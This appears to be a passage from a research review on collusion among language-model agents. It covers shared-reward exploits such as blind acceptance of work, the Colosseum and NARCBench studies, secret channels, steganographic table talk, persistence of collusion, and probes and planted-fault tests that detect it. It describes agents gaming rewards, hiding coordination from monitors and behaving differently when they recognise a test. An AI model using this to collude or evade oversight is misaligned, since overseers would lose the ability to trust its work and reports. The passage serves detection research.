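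where *x* is the agent's policy, *y* is its partner's and *p* is the adversary's. U is the agent's expected reward, and KL measures how far the adversary departs from the partner. A larger τ allows bigger departures. The adversary can't simply refuse to do the task unless the partner might plausibly do so too.

The researchers tested this on pairs of small language models that solved school mathematics problems over three rounds, seeing each other's answers after each round. They then paired models that hadn't trained together. Both models reached the right answer more often than after ordinary training, by a relative 2.8 to 19.3 per cent. The largest improvement was from 71.1 to 84.8 per cent of problems. This is encouraging evidence that such training can work for language models, but a mathematics problem gives two agents little reason to invent a code, so the gains may mostly reflect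 better handling of a partner's mistakes.

Models that haven't trained together can bring incompatible conventions to a task. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested prompted models on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which it is. They gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can give up 5 to let Bob see the animal, or signal for free with a light. Since they haven't agreed what the light means, showing Bob the animal is the better choice. But Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog.

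Telling the models that they were playing with a copy of themselves made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from paying to reveal the animal about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to pay consistently, but in other games it made them too cautious to develop a useful convention as they played.

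Two studies suggest that AI agents that work together for a long time may develop a shorthand that people don't share. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that language models settled on shorter, stable wording over repeated rounds only when trained to do so. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of AI systems formed stable conventions, but pairs of an AI system and a person did not. The studies differ on whether models need special training to form conventions.

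### Exploits that work with every partner

Varying an agent's partners discourages codes, because they raise the reward only with a partner that knows them, but it doesn't discourage behaviour that raises the reward with any partner. The table shows this in the review game, where the shared reward is the recorded score minus effort. Where there are inspections, the developer inspects one accepted item in ten and deducts 300 for each bad one.

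| Agents' conduct | Reward with familiar partner | Reward with unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Check every item | 3 | 3 |
| With inspections, use a code to check only the items the developer will inspect | 9.3 | 3 |
| Without inspections, accept everything | 10 | 10 |

The second row assumes that a reviewer paired with an unfamiliar producer can't read its signals and checks everything. Regular changes of partner therefore make the signals nearly useless. But blind acceptance doesn't need signals. If nobody inspects the items, it earns 7 more than checking does with any partner, so training will favour it however often partners change. The gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners is zero for both blind acceptance and honest checking, so a small gap doesn't show that agents are honest.

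Agents can also arrive at the same convention separately. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with other-play tend to hint at a card's rank to mean it is safe to play. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, models from different companies wrote programs that matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. They scored almost perfectly with unfamiliar partners, though nobody had told them to use this rule.

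This was harmless in a game, but reviewers from different companies might settle on an equally obvious way to fool a grader. Language models learn from much of the same text, so changing partners probably removes fewer of their shared habits than it does for small networks trained from scratch. Other-play may even favour an exploit that stands out as much as the 0.9 lever, because every agent can find it on its own.

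## Testing behaviour against a baseline and under changed conditions

A high recorded score is no evidence that agents are honest, because accepting work without checking it also raises the score. To find out what its agents have learned, a developer has to run experiments. It first states the intended objective in a form it can measure on at least a sample of the work. It then chooses a baseline and measures how far the agents' reward and the developer's own value differ from that baseline. Finally, it changes one condition at a time, such as the reviewer's partner, to see what the behaviour depends on. The developer should settle the objective and the baseline before seeing any results, because afterwards it can usually find some comparison that makes the agents look guilty or innocent.

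### Why the gap needs two numbers

Suppose the agents in the review game share a reward equal to the recorded score minus their effort, and the baseline is honest checking. The notes in the second row take the producer 1 unit of effort to write.

| Agents' conduct | Agents' reward | Change | Developer's value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every item | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Check with the help of the producer's notes | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
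| Accept everything | 10 | +7 | −2 | −5 |
| Check, but misread the results and accept half at random | 2 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| Reject everything | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Blind acceptance is the only case in which the agents gain (7) while the developer loses (5). If the developer looked only at its own loss, the incompetent reviewer would seem worse than the colluding one, and the developer might look for collusion in a pair that just needs better training. If it looked only at the agents' gain, it would flag the useful notes.

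### Choosing a baseline

Honest checking is an obvious baseline in a game this simple. In more complicated tasks, the developer may have to use something else.

One possible baseline is a computed equilibrium, which is what self-interested agents would do in a single round. This works well in markets, where it gives the competitive price. But when agents share a recorded score, blind acceptance is itself the equilibrium of the review game, so colluding agents would match the baseline.

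The best cooperative outcome is the most the developer could get. In the review game this is 6, which requires a producer that knows which of its items are bad and marks them. Blind acceptance falls 8 short, but honest checking also falls 3 short, so a gap alone isn't a sign of misconduct.

Pairing an agent with one that was trained separately helps show whether a behaviour depends on a particular partner, because the new partner has the same skills but no shared history with the agent. The swap also disrupts harmless conventions, as it did in Hanabi, where players' scores collapsed with unfamiliar partners. If every pair has independently learned blind acceptance, swapping partners won't change that behaviour.

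A single agent can also do both jobs, producing and reviewing the work under the same reward and instructions. If it also accepts everything, the exploit doesn't need two agents. However, an agent reviewing its own work may overlook the same mistakes twice, so it isn't a good guide to how many faults an honest pair would miss.

The developer can therefore measure the harm against honest checking or the best cooperative outcome, and use the other agents to investigate the cause.

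New agents can be a misleading baseline if they don't behave well themselves. In a pilot, Cahyono had pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents set prices in five simulated markets. In three of them, both sellers settled in a range around the monopoly price. They stayed in that range for all 30 of the following rounds when neither was replaced, but for only 9 of 30 when a new agent replaced one of them. The new sellers started near the highest price available, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller made customers worse off, even though the fall from 30 rounds to 9 could be mistaken for the end of a cartel.

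### Colosseum: regret and secret channels

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to compare what a coalition of language models plans with what it does. In one task, modelled on the project-tracking software Jira, agents act for software engineers who each claim one ticket or none. The team earns points for completing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points if an engineer claims a ticket they lack the skills or time for, or if two engineers claim the same one. In another task, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between them. In the third, agents schedule meetings.

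The agents first talk and then make their choices. Because the scoring formula is known, the researchers can calculate what a different choice would have earned without rerunning the conversation. As well as the team's regret (its shortfall from the best possible total), they calculate for each agent *i*

δᵢ = (the most agent *i* could have earned by changing only its own choice) − (what it earned)

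Coalition advantage = (average δ outside the coalition) − (average δ inside it)

For example, if the two members of a coalition could each have earned 1 more and the other agents could each have earned 4 more, the coalition advantage is 3.

All the agents could read a public channel. The researchers also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, and compared the results with runs of the same problems without it. In one condition, the two agents received no other encouragement. In another, the researchers told them in their prompts that they belonged to a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward. A separate language model rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

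| Result | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are weak evidence, because about half the models would show a rise by chance. The private channel raised the collusion score by an average of 0.51 across all 19 models (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents gained.

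Even the change in messages may not be collusion. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which one agent tells another which task it is claiming and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" That is what a good teammate should do. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

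Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its collusion score was the same with the channel as without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more, coordinated more readily and had a higher collusion score with the channel. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three tasks, even when told to collude. Larger models generally gained less than smaller ones from unprompted coalitions.

GPT-4.1 mini showed the clearest gain. Over 50 problems, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers had picked this model for the longer test because its first result was high, so the gain is more likely to be due to chance.

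Agents often planned to collude but didn't do it, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Kimi K2 agents, for example, gained little when told to collude. To test whether other agents had taken the best tickets first, the researchers let the colluders choose before anyone else, but this made little difference. Better choices were available, but the agents didn't take them. Across the 19 models, how collusive the messages looked had no significant relationship with how much the coalition gained.

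The hospital task shows the opposite danger, that a coalition can gain without visibly hurting the total. When the provisioner joined a coalition told to benefit itself quietly, the team's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coalition usually gained an advantage over the other agents. Coalitions that included the provisioner and were told to sabotage the team at their own expense raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. A developer who monitored only the total would therefore have detected the sabotage but missed the coalitions that quietly benefited themselves.

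Colosseum's measures require the auditor to know who is in the coalition, and its tasks involve a single round of decisions. This makes Colosseum less useful for auditing a pair of agents that trade favours over many hours.

### Regret audits of pricing algorithms

A market regulator usually can't see how a pricing algorithm works or what its rivals are thinking. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed auditing each seller from its own prices and sales instead. The audit asks whether the seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, if its rivals had charged what they did:

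Regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where uₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × (sales at price *p* in round *t*)

Here *c* is the seller's cost, T is the number of rounds, and σ is a rule for replacing prices. For example, σ might change every price of 0.60 to 0.52 and leave all other prices unchanged.

A seller in a cartel fails this test because it could earn more in the current round by undercutting its rival, and the formula leaves out the price war that might follow.

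Hartline and colleagues give an example in which two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. If the sellers compete, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. They earn more in total if they collude at about 0.60 and 0.66. At those prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per buyer, but it could have earned 0.177 by charging about 0.52. The difference, about 0.006 per buyer, is its regret. The second seller's regret is about 0.009.

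A weaker version of the test compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from a single fixed price. A seller can pass this while colluding. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more, because it would lose the benefit of charging the two groups differently. But it would earn more by charging the second group 0.60 instead of 0.66, so it fails the stricter test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that two sellers can pass the weaker test at high prices even if neither has private information.

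The audit needs a lot of data. The regulator sees how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the seller to pick its prices partly at random and record the probability of each price. If the seller charges a price 5 per cent of the time, each sale at that price counts 20 times in the estimate.

Suppose a seller can charge ten different prices, none above 1, and charges each at least 1 per cent of the time. By their formula, about 680 billion rounds of data would be enough to reduce the margin of error to 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence. The margin has to be about that small to detect the first seller's regret of 0.006. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* lets sellers avoid some prices altogether, by assuming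 the worst about what they would have earned at them. It still describes the method as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

Passing the audit proves only that the seller's prices could have been competitive. The regulator doesn't know the seller's exact cost, so it accepts any cost in a plausible range. In the example, 0.60 would be the first seller's best price if its cost were about 0.26, and 0.66 would be the second's if its cost were about 0.38. A regulator that accepted costs of up to 0.40 would pass both. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* found the same problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers, whose high prices began to look competitive when the audit allowed a wide range of costs. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

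A pass also applies only to the rounds in the data. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and a competitive one passes whenever it runs the competitive one.

Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller may have learned badly. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats this as acceptable because the audit identifies both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and algorithms that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat.

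This kind of audit would give the wrong answer in the review game with a shared reward. A reviewer that accepts everything gets the highest possible reward, so its regret is zero, while an honest reviewer's regret is 7. The audit measures regret in the agent's own reward, which works for sellers because a seller that maximises its profit against its rivals' current prices is competing. For agents with a shared reward, regret has to be measured in the developer's value instead. That regret is 5 for blind acceptance and zero for honest checking.

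### Changing one condition at a time

Once the developer has found a gap, it can test why it persists. It plants faults in otherwise normal items, so that it knows which ones are faulty, and counts how many faulty items the reviewer accepts. It then changes one condition and counts again. The table shows what to expect from a reviewer that cooperates as intended, one that colludes and one that is merely lazy.

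| Change | Intended cooperation | Collusion | Laziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the partner | Accepts few faults either way | Accepts fewer, if its leniency depends on the partner | Accepts as many as before |
| Stop the reward | Accepts few, unless it also stops trying | Accepts fewer, unless leniency has become a habit | Accepts as many as before |
| Wipe the agents' memory | Accepts few, but may work more slowly | Accepts fewer, if the arrangement is stored there | Accepts as many as before |
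| Close a private channel | Accepts few, but may lose useful information | Accepts fewer, if the agents need messages to coordinate | Accepts as many as before |
| Repair a channel that was too small for the evidence | Reads the evidence and rejects the faults | Still accepts faults, if it is protecting its partner | Leaves the evidence unread and accepts as many as before |
| Force one agent to reject its partner's work once | Partner goes on judging each item on its merits | Partner may retaliate, then return to accepting | Partner doesn't react |

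The collusion column uses "ifs" because a behaviour that survives a change in one condition may still be collusion that doesn't depend on that condition. Wiping the agents' memory, for example, can't remove a habit that training has built into their weights. The developer should therefore try several changes.

Forcing one agent to deviate, as Calvano and colleagues did with a price cut, is especially useful for finding reciprocity. In the review game, the developer could make one agent reject a good item from its partner, then see whether the partner becomes stricter about the first agent's work. Both agents should have similar work to review before and after the forced rejection, because a partner that suddenly receives worse items has an honest reason to reject more of them.

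A private channel can carry both useful information and secret deals, so exposing it may be better than closing it. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private messages of GPT-5.4 mini agents that had been told to collude, and report any deals to the public channel. Over 40 problems, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents could still talk, so the drop suggests that their deals depended on secrecy.

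### Sticky Collusion

Cahyono tested several of these changes on pairs that had already begun to collude. The pairs worked on a simplified version of Shi, Zhang and Yang's task, where complete logs never fit in the messages. Both agents used the same model, checked computer programs for bugs, and exchanged two rounds of messages instead of five.

Cahyono saved each pair's history as soon as both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then resumed it several times with a different change each time. The runs being compared therefore start from the same conversation, which removes much of the variation between pairs. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models, with 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

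| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty of 10 per unverified acceptance | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message explaining the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
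| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both agents replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Stopping the reward changed the behaviour of two of the models only a little. Explaining the penalty worked much better than imposing it silently, but only for GPT-6-Luna. The effects of deleting part of the agents' memory varied widely between models.

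Replacing one agent ended the pair's measured collusion, but the agent that stayed kept breaking the rule in most of its verdicts. When the reward stopped, a single replacement reduced the pair's collusion rate from at least 78 per cent to zero in every model, because that rate counts only episodes in which both agents accept, and the newcomer never did. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. A developer that looked only at the pair's rate would have wrongly concluded that the replacement had solved the problem.

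When the reward continued, a new agent paired with a colluder often began colluding too. With one colluder still in place, both agents accepted in at least two of the next five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs returned to collusion in every run, even when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model.

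Comparing partners can fail to reveal behaviour that began as collusion. DeepSeek's remaining agents were almost as lenient with a stranger as with their old partners, which could also be explained by laziness. Their leniency stands out only when they are compared with a fresh copy of the same model, which accepted nothing without a reward. Once their partners had gone, the remaining agents were arguably no longer colluding, because their leniency didn't depend on what the other agent did. But they still had the habit and could start colluding again.

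Cahyono also checked whether the agents were just repeating their past behaviour. He used histories from before they had begun to collude, when they mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule to let them accept work based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. They adapted at once to a looser rule, but didn't go back to a stricter one when the reward stopped.

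A small pilot with GPT-6-Luna suggests that agents kept colluding because they remembered being rewarded for it. Pairs that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Pairs that could remember five colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes after the reward ended, and stopped entirely as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

The colluding agents didn't become dishonest in general. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received their partner's full log, and told them that the partner would lose 10 points if it hadn't sent one. The colluding agents didn't lie in any of their 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance anyway, they accepted faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. These results, along with their nearly perfect record once they could send complete logs,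 suggest that they had come to trust summaries and weren't trying to protect bad work.

The rates in the table may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

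### An example with planted faults

Suppose a developer plants 100 faults in work from a reviewer's usual partner and 100 equally difficult ones in work from a stranger. The reviewer accepts 60 of the partner's faulty items and 20 of the stranger's. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of

40 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 40 ± 12

or about 28 to 52.

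In the review game, the agents would gain 400 from the 40 extra acceptances (10 each) and the developer would lose 800 (20 each), not counting any effort the reviewer saved.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer also caught 80 of the stranger's faults, which rules out the possibility that it can't detect them or is equally careless with everyone. However, the interval is valid only if the 200 verdicts are independent. If the faults come in batches of ten and verdicts within a batch are moderately correlated (0.3), the interval widens to about 16 to 64. The difference would still be clear, but the estimate of its size would be much less precise.

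The result doesn't show that the agents have a deal, because a reviewer with limited time may reasonably check its partner's work less if that work has nearly always been good. The developer can test this by giving the reviewer work from a stranger with an equally good record. If the reviewer accepts about 60 of the stranger's faults too, it is trusting a good record. If it accepts only 20, it is probably favouring its partner.

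The partner may also write more persuasive notes, or present its work in a way that hides faults. To check, the developer can swap the names on the partner's and the stranger's work. If the reviewer is now more lenient toward the stranger's work, its leniency depends on who it thinks did the work. If it is still more lenient toward the partner's work, something in the work or the notes is responsible, which could be clear writing or a private signal. The developer could then have another model rewrite the notes without changing their meaning, which should disrupt a signal that depends on particular words.

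Adding a reviewer that hasn't trained on the reward makes other results easier to interpret. The table shows how many of 100 planted faults each reviewer might accept.

| Trained reviewer, usual partner | Trained reviewer, stranger | Untrained reviewer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | The trained reviewer favours its partner |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | Training made the reviewer lenient with everyone |
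| 60 | 60 | 60 | The faults are too hard to find, or the model was already careless |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | No sign of favouritism on these faults |

In the second row, the reviewer may be gaming its score on its own, or it may have kept a habit it learned by colluding, as Cahyono's remaining agents did. The developer can try to trace the habit's origin by running the same test on copies of the model saved earlier in training. If the reviewer became lenient with its partner before it became lenient with strangers, the habit probably started between the two of them.

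In the last row, the reviewer accepted 20 of 100 faults in both conditions, but the interval for the difference is about ±11 points, so the reviewer could still be noticeably favouring its partner. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take almost 500 faults per condition.

All of these results could be wrong if the reviewer can detect a test. Suppose it detects that a third of the planted faults are artificial and rejects all of those, whoever they come from. The 60 partner faults it accepted were then among the 67 it did not detect, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, so the test understates how lenient it normally is. A reviewer that detected every planted fault could get a perfect score and still accept everything in its usual work.

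Recognising a test can also make an agent behave differently when it otherwise wouldn't. An unfamiliar partner may make the reviewer suspect a test, and it might be strict with the stranger only for that reason. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic for this reason, but didn't measure whether the agents realised they were being tested.

The developer can make tests harder to recognise by planting real mistakes from agents' past work and by introducing strangers during ordinary work. It should also inspect a random sample of accepted items that contain no planted faults. If the reviewer accepts 20 per cent of planted faults but 60 per cent of natural ones that are equally hard to find, it probably treats tests differently from its normal work.

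## Testing what agents say and what happens inside them

Planted faults can show that a reviewer favours its partner, but not whether the two agreed on this or knew that it broke a rule. The agents' messages and written reasoning, the text a language model produces for itself before it acts, sometimes show this. Developers who run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes.

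### What messages and reasoning can show

A developer that searches messages for a deal has to decide what counts as one. Cahyono used a test from Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which a language model reads what two reviewers wrote before they gave their verdicts. The model counts an agreement if one agent promises to accept the other's work and the other responds with the same promise, or if one proposes a rule for both and the other explicitly agrees. Unanswered proposals and pairs of unrelated promises don't count.

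Two reviewers may agree to accept work after checking everything, so an agreement to accept isn't necessarily collusion. The developer also needs to know whether the agents understood the rule they were breaking. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, some pairs agreed to accept because the complete log would not fit, so they clearly knew the rule required the complete log.

A reviewer's written reasoning can show why it accepted an item. It may write that it found no faults, that its partner's work is usually good, or that the partner accepted the reviewer's last item. All three reasons lead to the same verdict, but only the last suggests that the agents are trading approvals.

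### What the words leave out

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to find, and agents may not mention it in their reasoning. Rose and colleagues reproduced the review experiment with a Qwen3 model, and in 229 of 480 episodes at least one agent colluded. A language-model judge checked the agents' reflections and the reasons they gave for their verdicts, and found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 episodes. It could have missed deals made in the chat. Rose and colleagues also note that some of the agents may just have shown poor judgement.

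Messages can also suggest collusion that never happens, as when agents in Colosseum planned to collude and then didn't.

Agents can also give ordinary words an agreed meaning. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that language models could identify willing partners through clues in normal public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. A stricter monitor might catch more, but would probably also flag agents that were just working well together.

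Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, measured how much agents' public messages can reveal about collusion. They had committees of three to eight agents choose between two options, and secretly instructed some of the agents to push the worse one. In 57 per cent of 1,000 attempts to collude, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. They then had another model label what every public message argued for, and trained a classifier on the labels. When they allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of the other episodes, the classifier caught only 5 per cent of the attempts.

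However, Mohsin and Rahman's figures imply that only about 14 per cent of the quiet attempts succeeded, compared with 78 per cent of those in which a colluder spoke up. Checking public messages therefore misses a smaller share of the harmful attempts than of all attempts.

### Reading activations in NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench to test whether activations reveal collusion that public messages hide. It has three sets of scenarios.

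Core contains 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. Four agents discuss the options for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion version, two of them receive secret instructions to push the worse option, and they first make a plan together in a private channel. In the control version, all four receive honest instructions.

Transfer contains 72 runs across six other kinds of teamwork, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. In the code reviews, for example, one agent submits a program with a security flaw and its partner comments only on cosmetic points.

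Stego is a card game in which one player secretly tells another about the cards through ordinary-sounding table talk. Each pair agrees on its own code beforehand. Each version has 20 games.

The researchers used four models whose weights are public: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe for each model, which is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. They used only Core runs in which both colluders voted as planned and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the 50. The probe learned to separate the colluders from the honest agents in these runs. It gives agent *i* the score

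*s*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ · *d*

where *z*ᵢ is the agent's activations, put on a standard scale, and *d* is the direction that best separates the two groups. A higher score means that the activations look more like a colluder's.

Collusion involves a group, so Rose and colleagues tried five ways to combine the agents' readings. Suppose four agents score 3, 2, 0 and −1. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 3. Deception Split takes the average of the top two minus the average of the others, which is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. If the second agent had scored 0, Peak Suspicion would still be 3, but Deception Split would fall to 2.

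The table shows each method's AUROC on Transfer, with a probe trained only on committees. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it uses | Qwen3 | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Highest score | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
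| Deception Split | Gap between the top two scores and the rest | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Average, range and variance of the scores, plus the gap above | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All the agents' activations, in order of score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between agents' activations | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

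The GPT-OSS column covers only three of the six kinds of teamwork, because that model produced no usable collusion in the others.

Detection was almost perfect on familiar scenarios. When the researchers tested the probes on committees from fields left out of training, the best method scored 1.00 on every model. It scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game, but between 0.72 and 0.93 on Transfer.

These figures somewhat overstate how well a developer would do, because a developer has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. Deception Split worked best for Qwen3 on Transfer, but scored only 0.40 for GPT-OSS on the card game. It also assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight agents, the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on Transfer with Qwen3.

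Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, reran the probes on four models, including two that Rose and colleagues had used, and found the same pattern. The average AUROC was 0.993 on Core, 0.999 on the card game and 0.729 on Transfer. They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, then looks for a pair of agents that share more of these words with each other than with the rest of the group. It scored 0.921 on Core but 0.519 on Transfer, where agents have different jobs and so differ for reasons other than collusion. A producer and a reviewer also have different jobs, so the method would suit a panel of identical reviewers better.

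Rose and colleagues compared the probes with language models that read the table talk. Qwen3 caught 1 of the 20 colluding pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. When Claude Sonnet 5 was given examples of collusion from the committees, which the probes had trained on, it caught 11 of the 20 pairs and raised no false alarms. With examples from the card game, it caught all 20, so reading messages can work well if the developer already knows what to look for.

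### Colluding or only told to collude

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting the instructions. Rose and colleagues varied the wording and gave all the agents in a run the same final prompt, but the colluders still had different instructions earlier in their context.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same secret instructions and refused to follow them. The NARCBench probe failed to separate these agents from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. They then trained a new probe with refusers labeled as honest, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the context and took new readings of the same public replies, its AUROC fell to 0.61. Removing the instructions also made the inputs unlike those the probe was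 trained on, which may explain part of the fall.

Agents do seem to carry some internal trace of the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe scored 0.73 on colluders and refusers after the instructions were gone. The best version caught 45 per cent of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

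Another result has the same problem. Molinari and Bettineschi found concepts of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the activations of 86 out of 100 colluders just before they replied, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. The change in instructions may account for much of the difference.

Agents that learn to collude from a reward receive no such instructions for a probe to detect. In Rose and colleagues' version of the review experiment, which never told agents to collude, the five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on records that Shi, Zhang and Yang released. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 on the same records, because the agents discussed their deals openly. A deception probe may detect little in such cases if the agents have simply come to trust each other's summaries, as Cahyono's results suggest.

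Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed, to more closely approximate collusion learned in training. In a pilot, the fine-tuned agents voted for the worse option 96 per cent of the time, although nothing in their prompts mentioned collusion. The probe trained with refusers distinguished them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier experiments, it also flagged 21 per cent of the honest runs. The probe for decisions flagged none of the honest runs, but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding ones.

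This shows that a probe can detect a goal stored in the weights. But the agents had learned by imitating replies from agents told to collude, which may have left traces that training on a reward would not. Nobody has yet shown that these probes work on agents that learned to collude from a shared or traded reward.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that looks accurate on a benchmark may be wrong most of the time in use, because real collusion is probably much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 episodes are collusive, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

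90/(90 + 495) ≈ 15 per cent

On a benchmark where half the runs are collusive, the same detector would be right in about 95 per cent of its alarms.

Reducing false alarms helps a lot. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest episodes, about 48 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But lowering the false-alarm rate usually means catching less collusion. On Transfer, the best method for Llama caught only 38 per cent of collusive runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At those rates, 28 per cent of alarms would be correct and 62 of the 100 collusive episodes would go unnoticed. This estimate is rough because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm makes the rate almost 3 per cent.

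False-alarm rates can also change between tasks. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold to give 1 per cent false alarms on one task, and it gave 2.5 or 4 per cent on another. A developer should therefore reset the threshold for each task, using episodes it has good reason to believe are honest.

### Combining this evidence with behavioural tests

An alarm is a reason to test the agents' behaviour. Suppose the developer gives every flagged pair a planted-fault test that catches 80 per cent of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Of the 585 alarms, about 72 correct ones and 25 false ones would remain, so about 74 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

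This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors. But both may flag an innocent reviewer for the same reason, such as its trust in a partner with a good record. A detector also adds little if it depends on the verdicts that the behavioural test already counts. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, checking for a vote for the worse option gave an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. The developer should therefore take the detector's readings before the agents give their verdicts.

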